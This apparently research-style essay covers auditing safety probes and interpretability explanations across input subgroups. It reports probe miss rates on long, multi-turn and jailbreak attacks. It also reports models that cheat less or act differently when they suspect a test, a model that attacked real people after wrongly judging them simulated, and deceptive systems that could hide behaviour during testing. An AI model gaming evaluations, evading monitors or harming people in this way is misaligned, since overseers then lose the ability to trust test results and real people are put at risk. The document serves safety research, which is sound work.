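| Multi-turn security conversations | 3.3% | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| Long everyday requests | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short | 10.0% | 8.6% | 9.4% |
| Multi-turn | 35.9% | 26.3% | 29.3% |
| Long | 87.9% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Automatically generated jailbreaks | 43.4% | 42.5% | 35.5% |
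| **Weighted total** | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.4% |

The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. It missed one in ten short attacks and nearly nine in ten long ones. A simpler linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99.1% of the long attacks. The redesigned probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score. This reduced the miss rate on long attacks to 3.0% without any training on long inputs. Adding long inputs to the ordinary attention probe's training data reduced the rate to 1.3%, but training took 22 times as much compute.

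After the redesign, the share of missed long attacks fell by 85 percentage points, but the weighted total fell by less than one point. Kramár and colleagues give the false-alarm rate on everyday requests a weight of 50, the missed-attack rate 5, and the false-alarm rate on security questions 2, although their published totals fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks instead of 5. Missing every long attack would add less than two points to a probe's total with a weight of 2, and less than four with a weight of 5.

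Weights like these make sense because nearly all real requests are harmless and developers don't want to block them. Another probe missed none of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 6.5% of long everyday requests, which would probably make it unusable. Its weighted total was 4.5%. A weighted total is a sensible way to choose a cut-off, but it can't show that a probe works on every subgroup. Here, only the separate rates revealed the failure on long attacks.

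The redesigned probe also missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included some, and it raised more false alarms on harmless multi-turn conversations than the original did. No classifier that Kramár and colleagues tested was best on all nine rates. They conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to work broadly.

If a million short everyday requests included 100 short attacks, even the redesigned probe, used alone, would catch about 91 of the attacks but raise about 7,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tried sending the requests on which the probe was uncertain to a language model. With fewer than a tenth of the requests going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two classifiers together had a lower weighted error than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

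### When the model suspects a test

A script can label requests by length or number of turns, but it is much harder to label the inputs that a model classifies as likely tests. An explanation could easily work on those inputs and fail on the rest.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models before release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. Monitors typically read an agent's actions and written reasoning. If these become less informative, developers will have to rely more on explanations of what happens inside the model, and it will matter more whether those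 explanations hold outside tests.

There is evidence that some models act on a suspicion that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal analysis of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures don't show the size or direction of the effect on behaviour, as cheema points out.

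*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single environment, chosen because the model cheated in it, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

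In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), at OpenAI, compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, and a correct purpose shifted them in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. This differs from peralice's finding, but the two may be compatible, because the line in peralice's experiment mentioned both a test and what it measured. An auditor should therefore record both whether the model suspects a test and what it thinks the test is for.

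A model can also be wrong about how far a test extends. In July 2026, during a UK AISI security evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found in replications that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model could make the same mistake about a whole task in real use, so there are four subgroups:

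| | Model suspects a test | Model doesn't suspect a test |
|---|---|---|
| **Test** | Often well covered | Covered only if the test is realistic enough |
| **Real use** | Occurs if the model mistakes real use for a test | Has no test prompts, by definition |

The last subgroup may be the most important for safety. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, warns that a deceptive system that recognises tests could appear harmless during testing and act differently once in use. Such a system would resemble a hidden-trigger model whose trigger is the absence of a test, so no prompt it recognised as a test would activate the trigger.

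Checking an explanation only on an auditor's test prompts supports a claim only about those prompts. Suppose a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.95 when the model suspects a test and 0.60 when it doesn't. If the model suspects a test on 90% of the auditor's prompts, the circuit's mean faithfulness on them is 0.915. If the model suspects a test on only 10% of prompts in real use, the mean there is 0.635.

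An auditor can look for such a gap by labelling each prompt according to whether the model suspects a test, scoring the explanation on both groups, and repeating the check on recordings of real use with private details removed. The labels could come from the model's written reasoning, which may not mention the suspicion, or from a probe for test awareness, which would itself need checking. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, treat a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use and its tendency to do so as separate questions. An auditor should do the same, because a model that could recognise a test if asked may not think about it unprompted.

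Researchers can also steer the model's activations away from test awareness, and Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need enough access to do this. Steering could supply examples for the top-right subgroup, but it changes the same activations that a probe or circuit is supposed to explain, so it could itself cause a fidelity gap. Steering equally hard in an unrelated direction would be a useful control.

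### A procedure for deciding what has to pass

No study prescribes a full procedure for explanations. The following one is a proposal based on the results above:

1. Write down what people will use the explanation for, and list the subgroups that this use involves.
2. Require a separate pass on any subgroup where a single failure could do severe or irreversible harm, however rare the subgroup is. Require one too where there is a specific reason to expect a different mechanism, as with very long inputs or inputs on which the model doesn't suspect a test.
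3. Fix the pass marks before seeing the results. For a probe, fix the cut-off and the largest acceptable false-alarm rate as well.
4. Judge each subgroup by the worse end of its confidence interval. If it has too few inputs for a useful interval, record the result as unknown, not as a pass.
5. Weight the errors on the remaining subgroups by harm, and use the total to decide what to improve or test next.
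6. State in the claim which subgroups passed, which failed and which nobody tested.

Gao's study includes an example of the fourth step. He calculated that setting a cut-off for a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent harmless cases. One of his datasets had only 23, so he set no cut-off and made no claim about alarms, even though the probe's AUROC was 0.874. Without a cut-off there were no false alarms, which a careless author could have reported as a perfect result.

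For the fifth step, let *N*ⱼ be the number of inputs in subgroup *j*, *e*ⱼ the explanation's failure rate there, and *h*ⱼ the harm from relying on it when it fails. The expected harm is

*H* = Σ *N*ⱼ *e*ⱼ *h*ⱼ

This made-up example covers a million requests and shows why the severe subgroups should not be part of the total:

| Requests | Number | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
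| Everyday | 999,000 | 2% | 1 | 19,980 |
| Medical | 900 | 10% | 50 | 4,500 |
| Weapons | 100 | 40% | 10,000 | 400,000 |

The average failure rate is 2.0%. Halving the failure rate on everyday requests would nearly halve the average but reduce the expected harm by only about 2%, because the weapons requests account for 94% of the harm. If nobody had tested the weapons requests, the cautious assumption would be a failure rate of 100%, which would raise their expected harm to a million.

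The harm figures are guesses, and people will guess differently. If someone put the harm of a weapons failure at 100 instead of 10,000, everyday requests would dominate the total, and a 40% failure rate on weapons requests would look acceptable. A separate pass mark for weapons requests prevents this, because good results elsewhere can't make up for a failure on that subgroup.

For the sixth step, the wording should match the evidence:

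| Evidence on the subgroup | Wording the claim may use |
|---|---|
| Enough independent inputs, and a pass | "On single-turn requests in English, the probe missed 3% of attacks (95% interval: 1% to 6%) at a cut-off fixed in advance." |
| Too few inputs | "We had 23 harmless cases, too few to set a cut-off, and make no claim about false alarms." |
| Test prompts only | "The circuit matches the model on our test prompts. We don't know whether it does so in real use." |
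| No test | "We did not test requests in other languages, and this result does not cover them." |
| Clean data only | "We found no hidden mechanism on ordinary prompts, which is not evidence that the model has none." |

An unqualified claim such as "the circuit explains how the model refuses dangerous requests" covers all of these cases, so it needs evidence for all of them.

Gao uses a similar three-level scale for claims about probes. The lowest claim is that the activations contain information about the target. The next is that the activations improve predictions beyond what a specified monitor could learn from the visible text, and the highest is that the probe works as an alarm. Two of his four settings reached the middle level and the other two reached only the lowest, although all four had AUROCs of at least 0.87.

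### How useful a limited claim can be

Someone might reply that this asks for too much. No audit can test an unlimited number of possible subgroups, so a developer who waits for a complete check will never use any explanation. Refusing to use an imperfect probe can also do harm if the alternative is no monitoring.

Complete coverage is indeed impossible, but the procedure requires only separate passes on a short list of subgroups and an honest description of the rest. A claim with stated limits can still be enough to act on. If the attention probe for Gemini had passed only on short inputs, a developer could have used it on those and sent every long input to a language model. The 87.9% miss rate would then have done no damage, because the probe would never have handled a long attack alone.

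Limiting a claim to certain inputs works when software can tell whether a new input is within the limits. Software can easily check length, language and number of turns. But nobody can reliably check whether a model has internally classified an input as a test, or whether a prompt contains an unknown trigger. A developer therefore can't use a claim limited to "inputs without a trigger" to decide which inputs to trust, even if it is true.

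The reply is also weaker when people are trying to misuse a model. Attackers look for whatever a monitor misses and then use it repeatedly, so an untested subgroup that made up one in 100,000 inputs in past traffic may become much more common. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.
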